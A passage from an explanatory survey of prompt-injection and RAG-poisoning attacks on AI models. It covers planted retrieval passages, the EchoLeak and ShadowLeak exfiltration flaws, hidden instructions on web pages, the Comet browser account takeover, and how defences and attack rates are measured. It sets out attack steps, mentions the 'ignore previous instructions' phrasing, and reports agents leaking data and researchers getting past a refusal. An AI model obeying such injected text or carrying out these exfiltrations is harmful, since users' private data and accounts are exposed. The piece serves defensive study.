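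Korn tried both the plain false passages and a stronger attack, CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). CorruptRAG also uses one planted text per question. The text begins with the question to ensure retrieval, followed by a claim that the sources giving the correct answer are out of date. The success rates below cover only the questions that each system answered correctly before the attack.

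| System | Correct with no attack | Plain false passage succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The standard, agentic and recursive systems were about equally accurate without an attack, so a test of ordinary accuracy would not have shown how differently they respond to poisoned documents.

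The standard system's results also show how much each of Zou and colleagues' two conditions contributed. The plain false passage succeeded on 32.8% of all 921 questions. The search retrieved it for 61.5% of them, and it succeeded on 52.1% of those, which accounts for nearly all of the overall rate. CorruptRAG, which the search almost always retrieved, succeeded 83.0% of the time. Perfect retrieval would have raised the plain passage's success rate from about 33% to 52%, if the questions where it was missing are similar to the rest. The remaining 31 points of the gap came from CorruptRAG's wording, which discredits the other sources. Korn found that this wording accounted for most of the difference in every system except the debate system.

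Korn's experiment cannot show why the recursive system did better. It may have compared the sources more carefully, or the false text may have carried less weight among 2,600 passages than among ten. Even without an attack, the debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions, though Korn warns that this version differs from the original. None of the systems often told the user about a conflict. Under CorruptRAG, the grading model classified at most 21.6% of answers as correct with a warning, and a check against human labels suggests that about half of those classifications were wrong.

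Korn used the same planted texts against all four systems, so an attacker who knew how a system worked might do better. Still, the agentic result agrees with an early finding by Zou and colleagues, whose attack succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions against an agent that could search in several steps, compared with 91% or more against the standard system.

### How the subject of the collection changes the result

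In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested whether the same attack works equally well on two collections, one of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security and one of 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER collection. The attack used two planted documents, one that looked mostly harmless and one with malicious advice, such as how to switch off a login check. It counted as successful only if the search returned both documents for the target question and rarely returned them for harmless ones. Thornton calls the second requirement stealth and sets the limit at 30% of harmless questions.

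In nine trials on each collection, the attack succeeded once on the security collection and never on Wikipedia. The search returned both planted documents for the target question in all nine Wikipedia trials, compared with four of the nine on the security collection. The Wikipedia attacks failed because the search also returned the documents for too many harmless questions, which would make them easier to notice. According to Thornton, vocabulary about attacks stands out in a general encyclopedia because few other articles use it. In a security collection, many honest documents use the same words, so a planted one is easier to hide but competes with more documents for retrieval. Chang and colleagues' finding about the fifth-best passage is consistent with this explanation.

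Thornton also tested hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with a traditional keyword search called BM25. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The hybrid score is

score = α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score)

with both parts scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In 50 attacks on the security collection, embeddings alone returned both planted documents 19 times. Hybrid retrieval never did, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With 50 trials, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Attacks designed for the hybrid system got both documents retrieved in 20% to 44% of 25 trials.

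Thornton recommends hybrid retrieval as a first defence, but it did not work on every collection. In a further 25 trials on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, it returned both planted documents every time. The attacks were also specific to their targets. In a small case study on 156,777 documents from a network security company, texts optimised for other collections were never retrieved, while texts optimised with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second.

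The language model also mattered. When Thornton put the planted documents straight into the context, Llama 4 repeated the malicious advice in 14 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3 in 7 of 15. Thornton was assuming that retrieval had already succeeded, the same shortcut that Chang and colleagues criticise.

### Defences built for retrieval

Several defences try to reduce the influence of a planted passage after the search returns it. Each relies on an assumption about how planted passages differ from legitimate ones. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested some of these defences against PoisonedRAG texts. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They adapted the defences to a common setup, so their figures do not describe the original systems exactly.

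RobustRAG isolates passages by having the model answer the question from each one, or each small group, separately. Software then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that several of them share. One planted passage can therefore spoil only one answer. The defense requires genuine passages to outnumber planted ones, and enough of the genuine ones must contain the answer. In the library example, only one genuine passage gives the ordinary closing time, so a single false one would produce a tie. Isolation is also better suited to questions that one passage can answer, and many HotpotQA questions need facts from two.

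Dahal and Xiong's results fit the first assumption. Their version of RobustRAG reduced wrong answers on Natural Questions when one passage was planted. With five, it still presented the attacker's answer as correct on 57% of the questions that a grading model could clearly judge.

TrustRAG filters the retrieved passages and then has the model assess what remains. The filter groups passages whose embeddings lie close together and removes suspicious clusters. It works best when an attacker plants several similar texts, because a single text has nothing to cluster with. The model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training to resolve any conflicts. This step relies on the training data having included something relevant to the question. That may be true for a well-known fact, but companies often set up RAG because the model was not trained on their documents.

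A simpler approach is to look for unusual retrieval scores. If a planted passage scores far above the genuine ones, the software can detect the gap and refuse to answer. Dahal and Xiong set two such detectors to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, neither caught any of the 96 such responses, since high scores no longer stand out when nearly every passage has one. On Natural Questions, the better detector caught 36 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

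Zou and colleagues tested more general defenses. Perplexity filtering relies on planted text reading unnaturally, and it could not catch most of the planted texts without also rejecting many legitimate ones. Removing duplicate texts made no difference. Rewording the question before the search should help if the planted text depends on the exact wording, but the attack still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. Retrieving more passages is meant to let legitimate text outweigh the planted text. With 50 passages, about five of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell sharply to 41%, but the model had to read ten times as much text for every question.

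A defence that assumes planted passages are rare will fail against an attacker who can add several, and one that looks for similar passages may miss a single planted passage. An operator could combine the two, but both try to protect the answer and neither restricts what an agent may do after reading a bad passage. Information-flow control is meant to impose that restriction.

### Errors that the success rate does not show

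Researchers usually judge these defences by how many attacks they stop. Dahal and Xiong argue that this can hide new errors, because a defence changes the answers to other questions too. They recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence. Let P be the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and J the share where it introduces that answer. The net benefit is

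N = P − J

They also measured H, the change in how often the attacker's answer appears when the knowledge base is clean.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. The answer therefore appeared in 60 of 100 responses both before and after, and N was 0. On the clean knowledge base, the attacker's answer appeared in 12 more responses with TrustRAG than without it. With five planted passages, however, TrustRAG removed the answer from 65 responses and introduced it in only one.

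These automatic counts include any response that mentions the attacker's answer, even one that rejects it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the system had mentioned the planted claim while questioning or rejecting it. By this stricter reading, TrustRAG produced a net gain of 10 questions. The results still support the claim that defences introduce errors, but there were fewer errors than the automatic count indicated.

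The scoring method can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong had a second model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table shows the number of responses out of 100 on Natural Questions with one planted passage.

| Defence | Mentions the attacker's answer | Judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |
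| Adapted RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| Adapted TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

RobustRAG did slightly better in the first column, and TrustRAG did clearly better in the second. Warning the model about unreliable evidence improved neither measure, and on HotpotQA it raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

The second column is not fully reliable either. In a sample of 100 responses, the judge gave a definite verdict about endorsement on 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched the human reviewers'. It gave no definite verdict on many others, and the table does not count those as endorsements.

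A defence can also lower both numbers by making the system's answers vague. To check for this, Dahal and Xiong asked 200 questions on a clean version of each collection. On HotpotQA, the judge marked 87 answers correct without a defence and 29 with TrustRAG. It could not classify 80 answers without a defence and 147 with TrustRAG, so the true loss of accuracy could be nearly as large as these counts suggest or much smaller.

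## Email: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

To poison a company's knowledge base, an attacker needs a way to add a document to it, but a mailbox is designed to accept messages from strangers. Anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into the mailbox that the employee's AI assistant searches. The same mailbox holds contracts, salary discussions and password resets.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When a user asks it a question, it searches their email, their files, the company's internal sites and their Teams chats. Only employees can ask it questions, but an outsider can get text into its context by sending an email. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider steal confidential data from Copilot with a single email.

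EchoLeak was a zero-click flaw, meaning the victim did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper on prompt injection, describes an earlier flaw in the same product that did require a click. A phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found inside a link, but the data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

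### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Two accounts describe the attack in detail. One comes from the head of the team that found it, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The other is a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, who worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. In general terms, it went as follows:

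1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text. It contains instructions to put the most sensitive information available into a web address on the attacker's server.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a routine question, for example about the company's rules on leave.
3. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal files and puts them all in the context.
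4. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's address contains the private data.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, and the request carries the data out.

The last step works because a browser has to send an image's full address to request it. Any text in that address ends up in the server's log, even if no image exists.

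Microsoft had three safeguards against such an attack. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images. The attack got past all three, and it evaded the content security policy by sending the request through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed. Aim's researchers first developed a version that required the user to click a link, then one that required the user to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, and finally this one, which required no action. Copilot also left the email out of the sources it cited, so the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

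The email still had to be retrieved, and the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. Ravia's team did not know how Copilot ranked its results, but assumed for simplicity that it compared embeddings. If a system splits an email into n chunks with embeddings v_1 … v_n, a question q retrieves at least one of them when

max_j cos(q, v_j) > t

where t is the score needed to reach the top k. A short email on one subject can pass this test for only a few questions. Aim's email was long and covered several subjects that employees often ask about, which gave it a chance with many different questions, unlike the single-question emails in Chang and colleagues' tests. Ravia reports that the long email was retrieved for various topics, but gives no success rate for this step or for the attack as a whole.

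The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the files retrieved for the question and details such as the user's name. The attacker did not need to know what information the company had, because the model picked out the most sensitive item. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot open internal files. But in Ravia's account, the instructions drew only on material already in the context, so what the attacker could take would have depended on what the employee asked.

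### The model's weakness and the software's

Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM Scope Violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to read files for it. The email's author had no right to see the company's files, but the model had access to them and followed the email's instructions on what to do with them.

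This weakness was in the model and follows from the way every language model receives its input, as a single stream of tokens. The other weaknesses were in the software around the model.

| Step | Component | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The email passes the incoming check | Classifier | Did not recognise the payload |
| The email and internal files enter the same context | Retrieval software | Mixed outside mail with the company's own documents |
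| The email determines what happens to the files | Language model | Followed instructions from an untrusted source |
| The answer contains an outside address | Output filter | Missed the address |
| The data leaves without a click | Browser and content security policy | Loaded images automatically and allowed a service that passed the request on |

The attack needed both kinds of weakness. The model had to follow the email's instructions, and gaps in the output filter and the security policy had to let the data leave the company.

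The attack also required Copilot to find a secret among unrelated documents and write it into an address in the correct form. Ravia attributes Copilot's success at this to the ability of its underlying model, GPT-4, to follow complex instructions, which also made the product useful.

### The severity score, the fix and the evidence on exploitation

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave EchoLeak different scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft's score was 9.3, or critical, and the NVD's was 7.5, or high. The record at GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, includes the parts of each score. Both organisations rated exploitability at 3.9, since the attack worked over the internet and needed no account, special conditions or action by the user. They disagreed about the impact:

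NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The scoring system applies the factor of 1.08 when a flaw in one component causes harm beyond the part of the system that the component's security rules cover. Microsoft decided that EchoLeak did this, but the NVD disagreed. Microsoft also counted a small risk that the attacker could alter data as well as read it. Both organisations rated the loss of confidentiality as high, and the difference in their scores reflects how they drew the boundaries of the system.

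Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix reached every customer without their having to install an update. In its advisory of 11 June, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the flaw but does not explain what it changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips some links and images from incoming external mail and reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of such mail.

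Nobody has reported an attack on a real victim. Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited and rated further exploitation "less likely". Three days after the advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but outsiders cannot check independently. When Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, they mean it worked on a real product. As far as the public record shows, the victim in the demonstration was a test account or its equivalent.

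### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

On the day of the advisory, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Five days later he set out the common pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). A system is open to this kind of theft when it combines three things:

- access to private data;
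- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Email supplies the first two, private data and untrusted content. Sending mail supplies the third, a way to get data out, so an assistant that can both read and send email has all three without any other tool. Copilot could not send email by itself, but it could write an answer containing an image, and the browser sent data out when it loaded that image. A link can also leak data if the user clicks it.

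The chance of a successful theft is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(theft) = P(payload and private data share a context) × P(model follows the payload) × P(data gets out)

where each step assumes that the one before it has happened. Willison's three elements correspond to the first and last terms. If a system can reduce either to zero, the model may still follow the payload but the theft fails. The middle term depends on the model and on any classifier in front of it, and nobody knows how to make it zero.

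Willison is therefore suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate that he considers a failing grade in web security. Email shows why. Suppose a filter stops each malicious email with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A filter that catches one email will probably catch others like it, so their chances of getting through are not independent. But an attacker can vary the wording with almost no effort and needs only one success.

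Reddy and Gujral propose fixes for EchoLeak that address different parts of this combination, but each has a drawback or gives incomplete protection.

| Fix | Element removed | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outside email out of the assistant's searches | Untrusted content from strangers | The assistant cannot answer questions about that mail |
| Answer from internal files or outside email, but never both | None, but private files and outside text no longer meet | The assistant cannot compare a customer's email with an internal document |
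| Limit which files the assistant can read | Part of the private data | Whatever it can still read remains exposed |
| Block outside links and images in answers | One way out | Other ways out remain |
| Ask the user before contacting an outside address | Automatic ways out | The user may approve the request |
| Label outside text, or screen it with a classifier | None | The model is less likely to follow the payload, but still may |

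Reddy and Gujral also rate the defences against each step of the attack, though they ran no tests. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic leak. They do not expect labelling outside text to stop it, although elsewhere they suggest that separating trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. Copilot already had a content security policy when Aim attacked it, so a stricter one would help only if none of the services it allows can pass data on.

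Willison lists 14 similar flaws reported between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is the easiest change to make without losing features, because few users need an assistant to load images from unknown sites, while most want it to read their mail. But private data and untrusted text still share a context, so any route the vendor has overlooked exposes the data again.

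### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack in which the assistant itself contacted the attacker's server. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes searching and reading before it writes a report, and that users can connect to Gmail. Radware's researchers sent an email containing instructions that the recipient might not see. After reading it, the agent found an employee's name and address in another email and opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained them.

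Getting Deep Research to take an action was harder than getting the model in EchoLeak to write an address into its answer. The agent refused the researchers' first, direct instructions, and later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers eventually found wording that got past its safeguards. They report a 100% success rate in repeated tests but don't say how many tests they ran. Their demonstration also made retrieval easy, since the user asked the agent to go through that day's emails.

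OpenAI's servers made the request, not the user's device. A company that monitors its employees' browsers and network traffic would have seen only an ordinary ChatGPT session. Radware contrasts this with EchoLeak, where the leak began when the user's browser displayed the answer. The two attacks differ less than this suggests, because in EchoLeak the browser contacted a Microsoft service, which passed the data on. Radware also found no limits on which addresses the agent could open, whereas Copilot's browser page could load images only from an approved list. Radware sells protection against such attacks, as Aim did, and both companies present their findings as a reason to buy it.

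Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. ChatGPT now refuses to add data to web addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Radware soon got around this restriction with an attack it named ZombieAgent. It reported the new flaw in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

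In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three began with an email that Microsoft's classifier failed to stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, but each sent data out by a different route. One used an image, as EchoLeak had, but fetched it through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In another, Copilot ran code that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft's documentation stated that such code had no access to outside networks.

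In the remaining attack, Copilot put a web address containing the stolen data into a document and saved the document to the company's online storage. Microsoft's background software then opened the address while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended, so a safeguard that checks only what appears in the chat would miss it. The researchers got the same result with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. They reported the three flaws in July and August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

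Data can leak even without a web request. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* covered a test by the security company Check Point, in which ChatGPT passed a user's Gmail data to another account through an internal service that both accounts could reach. The payload arrived in a prompt or a shared conversation, not an email. OpenAI has closed that path, but blocking outside addresses would not have closed it.

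Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw, published in March 2026 and rated 7.1, that let hidden instructions in an email change Copilot's summary of that email. An attacker could use this to put a phishing message in the assistant's own answer, where the user would be more likely to trust it. The attack worked only if the user then did what the summary suggested.

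## Web pages: hidden instructions on public sites and the browser agents that read them

Text on a web page can affect any assistant that opens the page. An attacker can therefore reach many victims with a single page without knowing who they are, whereas an attacker who uses email has to choose a mailbox and send something to it.

### How a page becomes context

When software requests a web page, the server returns headers followed by the page's HTML. The headers are short lines of technical information, such as the file type, which a browser reads but does not display. The HTML contains the page's text and tags that control its structure and appearance. An application can pass all of this to a language model or convert it first, and the form it uses determines which hidden text reaches the model.

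| What the model receives | Hidden text that it may contain |
|---|---|
| Raw response (headers and HTML) | Everything the server sent |
| HTML only | Everything except the headers, with tags that may reveal what is hidden |
| Plain text, with the tags removed | Text hidden by its colour, size or position, with nothing to mark it as hidden |
| Accessibility tree, a list of the page's text, links and buttons made for screen readers | Some of the same text, depending on the method of hiding |
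| Screenshot | Text too small or faint for a person to notice |

White text on a white background is invisible to a person viewing a web page. Software that extracts the page's text by removing the HTML tags still copies the hidden words, and the model receives no sign that visitors can't see them. The same trick works in a PDF.

A browser agent reads pages in one or more of these forms and can also click, type and open other pages. What it has read stays in its context while it acts. Many of these agents run in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to other sites.

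### The attacker's own page and other people's pages

An attacker who owns a website controls everything its server sends and can send AI agents a different version of a page from the one people see. The difficulty is getting an agent to visit, which usually takes a search result or a link. Some links also carry text that writes to an assistant's memory.

An attacker who posts on someone else's site can reach that site's existing visitors. Many sites let strangers add comments, reviews or job listings. But the site's owner decides what formatting to allow, and moderators may delete the text.

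An advertisement can appear on many sites at once. A browser agent loads the live page, so it may read advertisements that are missing from Common Crawl's archive.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) measured how often website owners and others plant instructions for AI systems. The study processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as www.example.org).

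Running a machine-learning detector on so many pages would have cost too much, so the team searched for known phrases. They collected typical wording, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, from earlier research and security reports, then swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches.

Many of these matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches, checked them, and kept those that functioned as instructions to an AI system. They accepted every match in a header, because these phrases have no ordinary purpose there. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

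On these figures, such injections are rare, although Khodayari and colleagues call them widespread. The count is a lower limit because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text inside images, and the archive contains little from social media or pages that require a login. It also cannot reveal instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

To study more examples, the team searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The services returned only pages that matched the phrases, so the extra examples can't help estimate how common injections are.

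In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content to a site, such as job listings, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar posts. Many of the pages result from a few people's decisions. One instruction, to write a story on a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Across all three sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

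About half of the injections were in headers, and 70% were in parts of the response that browsers never display. In January 2026, the team also loaded the pages to check the injections in ordinary page elements. Of the 2,939 they could still find, 92% were invisible to a visitor, mostly because of their colour or position or because something covered them. An instruction in a header does not reach a model that receives only the page's text, so many of these injections would not reach many of the systems they were meant for.

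Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time.

### Pranks, protests, promotion and harm

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by their apparent purpose. One injection can fall into several categories, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Example | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the output of any AI system that reads the page | Asking for random numbers | 8,469 |
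| Protect personal information or copyright | Forbidding the use of the text for training | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | Asking an AI system to include a certain word in a form | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, page or person | Asking for a positive review | 1,521 |
| Run a destructive or disruptive command | Deleting files or a database | 157 |
| Steal information | Asking for secrets in the context | 13 |
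| Unclear | Replacing the task for no evident reason | 2,632 |

Destructive commands and theft together make up at most 1.1% of the injections. Promotion is more common and can mislead users, though it rarely endangers their data. Forty-eight of the promotional injections recommended a job candidate to software that screens applications.

The first row is the hardest to interpret. Khodayari and colleagues class these injections as offensive, but a prankster and a site owner who objects to scraping (the automated copying of web pages) could both ask for random numbers. The injections seem largely aimed at scrapers, and site operators wrote most of the injections in Common Crawl, so many of them may be protests.

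Google searched several editions of Common Crawl in a similar way, then had its Gemini model sort the matches and people check the results. It found an invisible instruction for assistants to change their tone, and another for them to add useful context to their summaries. One site tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finished loading. Some businesses used injections to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors.

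Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete a user's files. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google did not see a significant number of advanced attacks, such as those using methods that researchers had already published. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no counts. If the starting number was small, a few new pages could account for the rise.

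### Whether models obeyed the injections

To test whether these texts work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections, each with a page that contained it. They gave 13 models each page in four forms and asked for one summary of each, which made 5,200 trials. They did not adapt the injections to the model. The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection.

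| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8.0% of their plain-text trials. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that tags and other structure, which plain text lacks, help a model recognise hidden text.

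They warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly due to failed trials, since some pages were too long for some models. These failures explain little of the difference, because without them the HTML rate would be about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text.

The test used only one task and the models had no tools, so it cannot show how often an agent would have acted on these injections. If followed, most of the injections would at worst have produced nonsense.

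### The Comet browser and a comment on Reddit

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can operate it. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that an attacker could take control of this assistant through a comment on a public website. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

Their demonstration used a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and clicked Comet's button to summarise it, the assistant read the comment and found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page. It then asked Perplexity to send a one-time login code and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the code, which were enough for an attacker to take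 over the account. The user did nothing after the first click. At one step, the attack also got around Perplexity's existing authentication.

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. This policy would have stopped a script on Reddit from reading the user's Gmail, but Comet's assistant could read it because the assistant moved between sites with the user's access. The browser could not detect that the Reddit comment was directing the assistant. The attack had all three of Willison's elements, since Gmail held the private data, the comment was the untrusted content and the reply carried the data out.

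According to Chaikin and Sahib, the flaw was that Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. They recommended that browsers keep the two apart, check each proposed action against the request, and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email. They also suggested keeping agent browsing separate from ordinary browsing, because an assistant summarising a Reddit page does not need access to Gmail.

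Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was fixed, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It later added a note that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack.

In October, Brave found that Comet would also follow instructions in a screenshot. PPC Land reports that the text was so close in colour to the background that a person would be unlikely to see it. Willison could not tell from Brave's October post whether the vendors had fixed the flaws it described, and he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents in general. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

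Brave, a competitor, demonstrated that the attack was possible in a product people were using, but its report gave no success rate.

### How repeated attempts add up

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, as with the 20 emails sent past a filter. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

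P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100,

P(100) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A model that resists 99% of attacks would probably fail at least once in 100 attempts. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. An attack that fails against a model in one situation will often fail there again, while another situation may be easy to exploit every time. If p_s is the chance of success in scenario s, and there are S scenarios, the average is

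P(n) = (1/S) Σ [1 − (1 − p_s)^n]

In the most extreme case, an attack always works in 1% of scenarios and never in the others, so P(n) stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. The result for a fixed attack lies between this 1% and the 63% above. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better by raising p_s.

Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can make repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its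 graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200.

On a web page, each attempt may also target a different agent. If a payload works on 1% of 10,000 visiting agents, the attacker can expect about 100 successes from one page without changing it. The actual number could be far higher or lower, since many of those agents may run the same model and respond in the same way.

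### What developers report about browser agents

The most detailed developer figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests released with it in July 2026. Anthropic tested four models in 129 browser scenarios with attacks by professional testers, who had ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives results for the models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before responding.

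| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |

Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One part checks web pages and other incoming material for instructions, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's product always runs the first part, so the columns without safeguards show results for the model alone, not for the product customers use.

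The successes against Opus 5 all came from 11 scenarios. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts means about 48 successes. If they had been spread evenly and independently, about 41 scenarios would have had at least one.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the zero in the last column with OpenAI's statement in December that the problem may never be fully solved. But 0 in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and the result applies only to auto mode. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but does not explain whether the testers revised their attacks against each model or against the safeguards.

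Progress is hard to track because the tests change. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per scenario against its browser extension running Opus 4.5. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded; with them, 1.4% did. The much higher rate for the later Opus 4.8 may mean the newer test was harder, the model was weaker, or both.

The Opus 5 card also compares models from different companies, using a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a competition that Gray Swan organised with government institutes and AI developers. The attacks covered coding, tools and computer use rather than browsing in particular. With one attempt, they succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company.

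### Attacks that learn from failure

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from an outside test. The test started with injections from pages that a publicly used browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers work at Perplexity and two universities, so the test was independent of the companies whose models they tested, but not of the browser industry.

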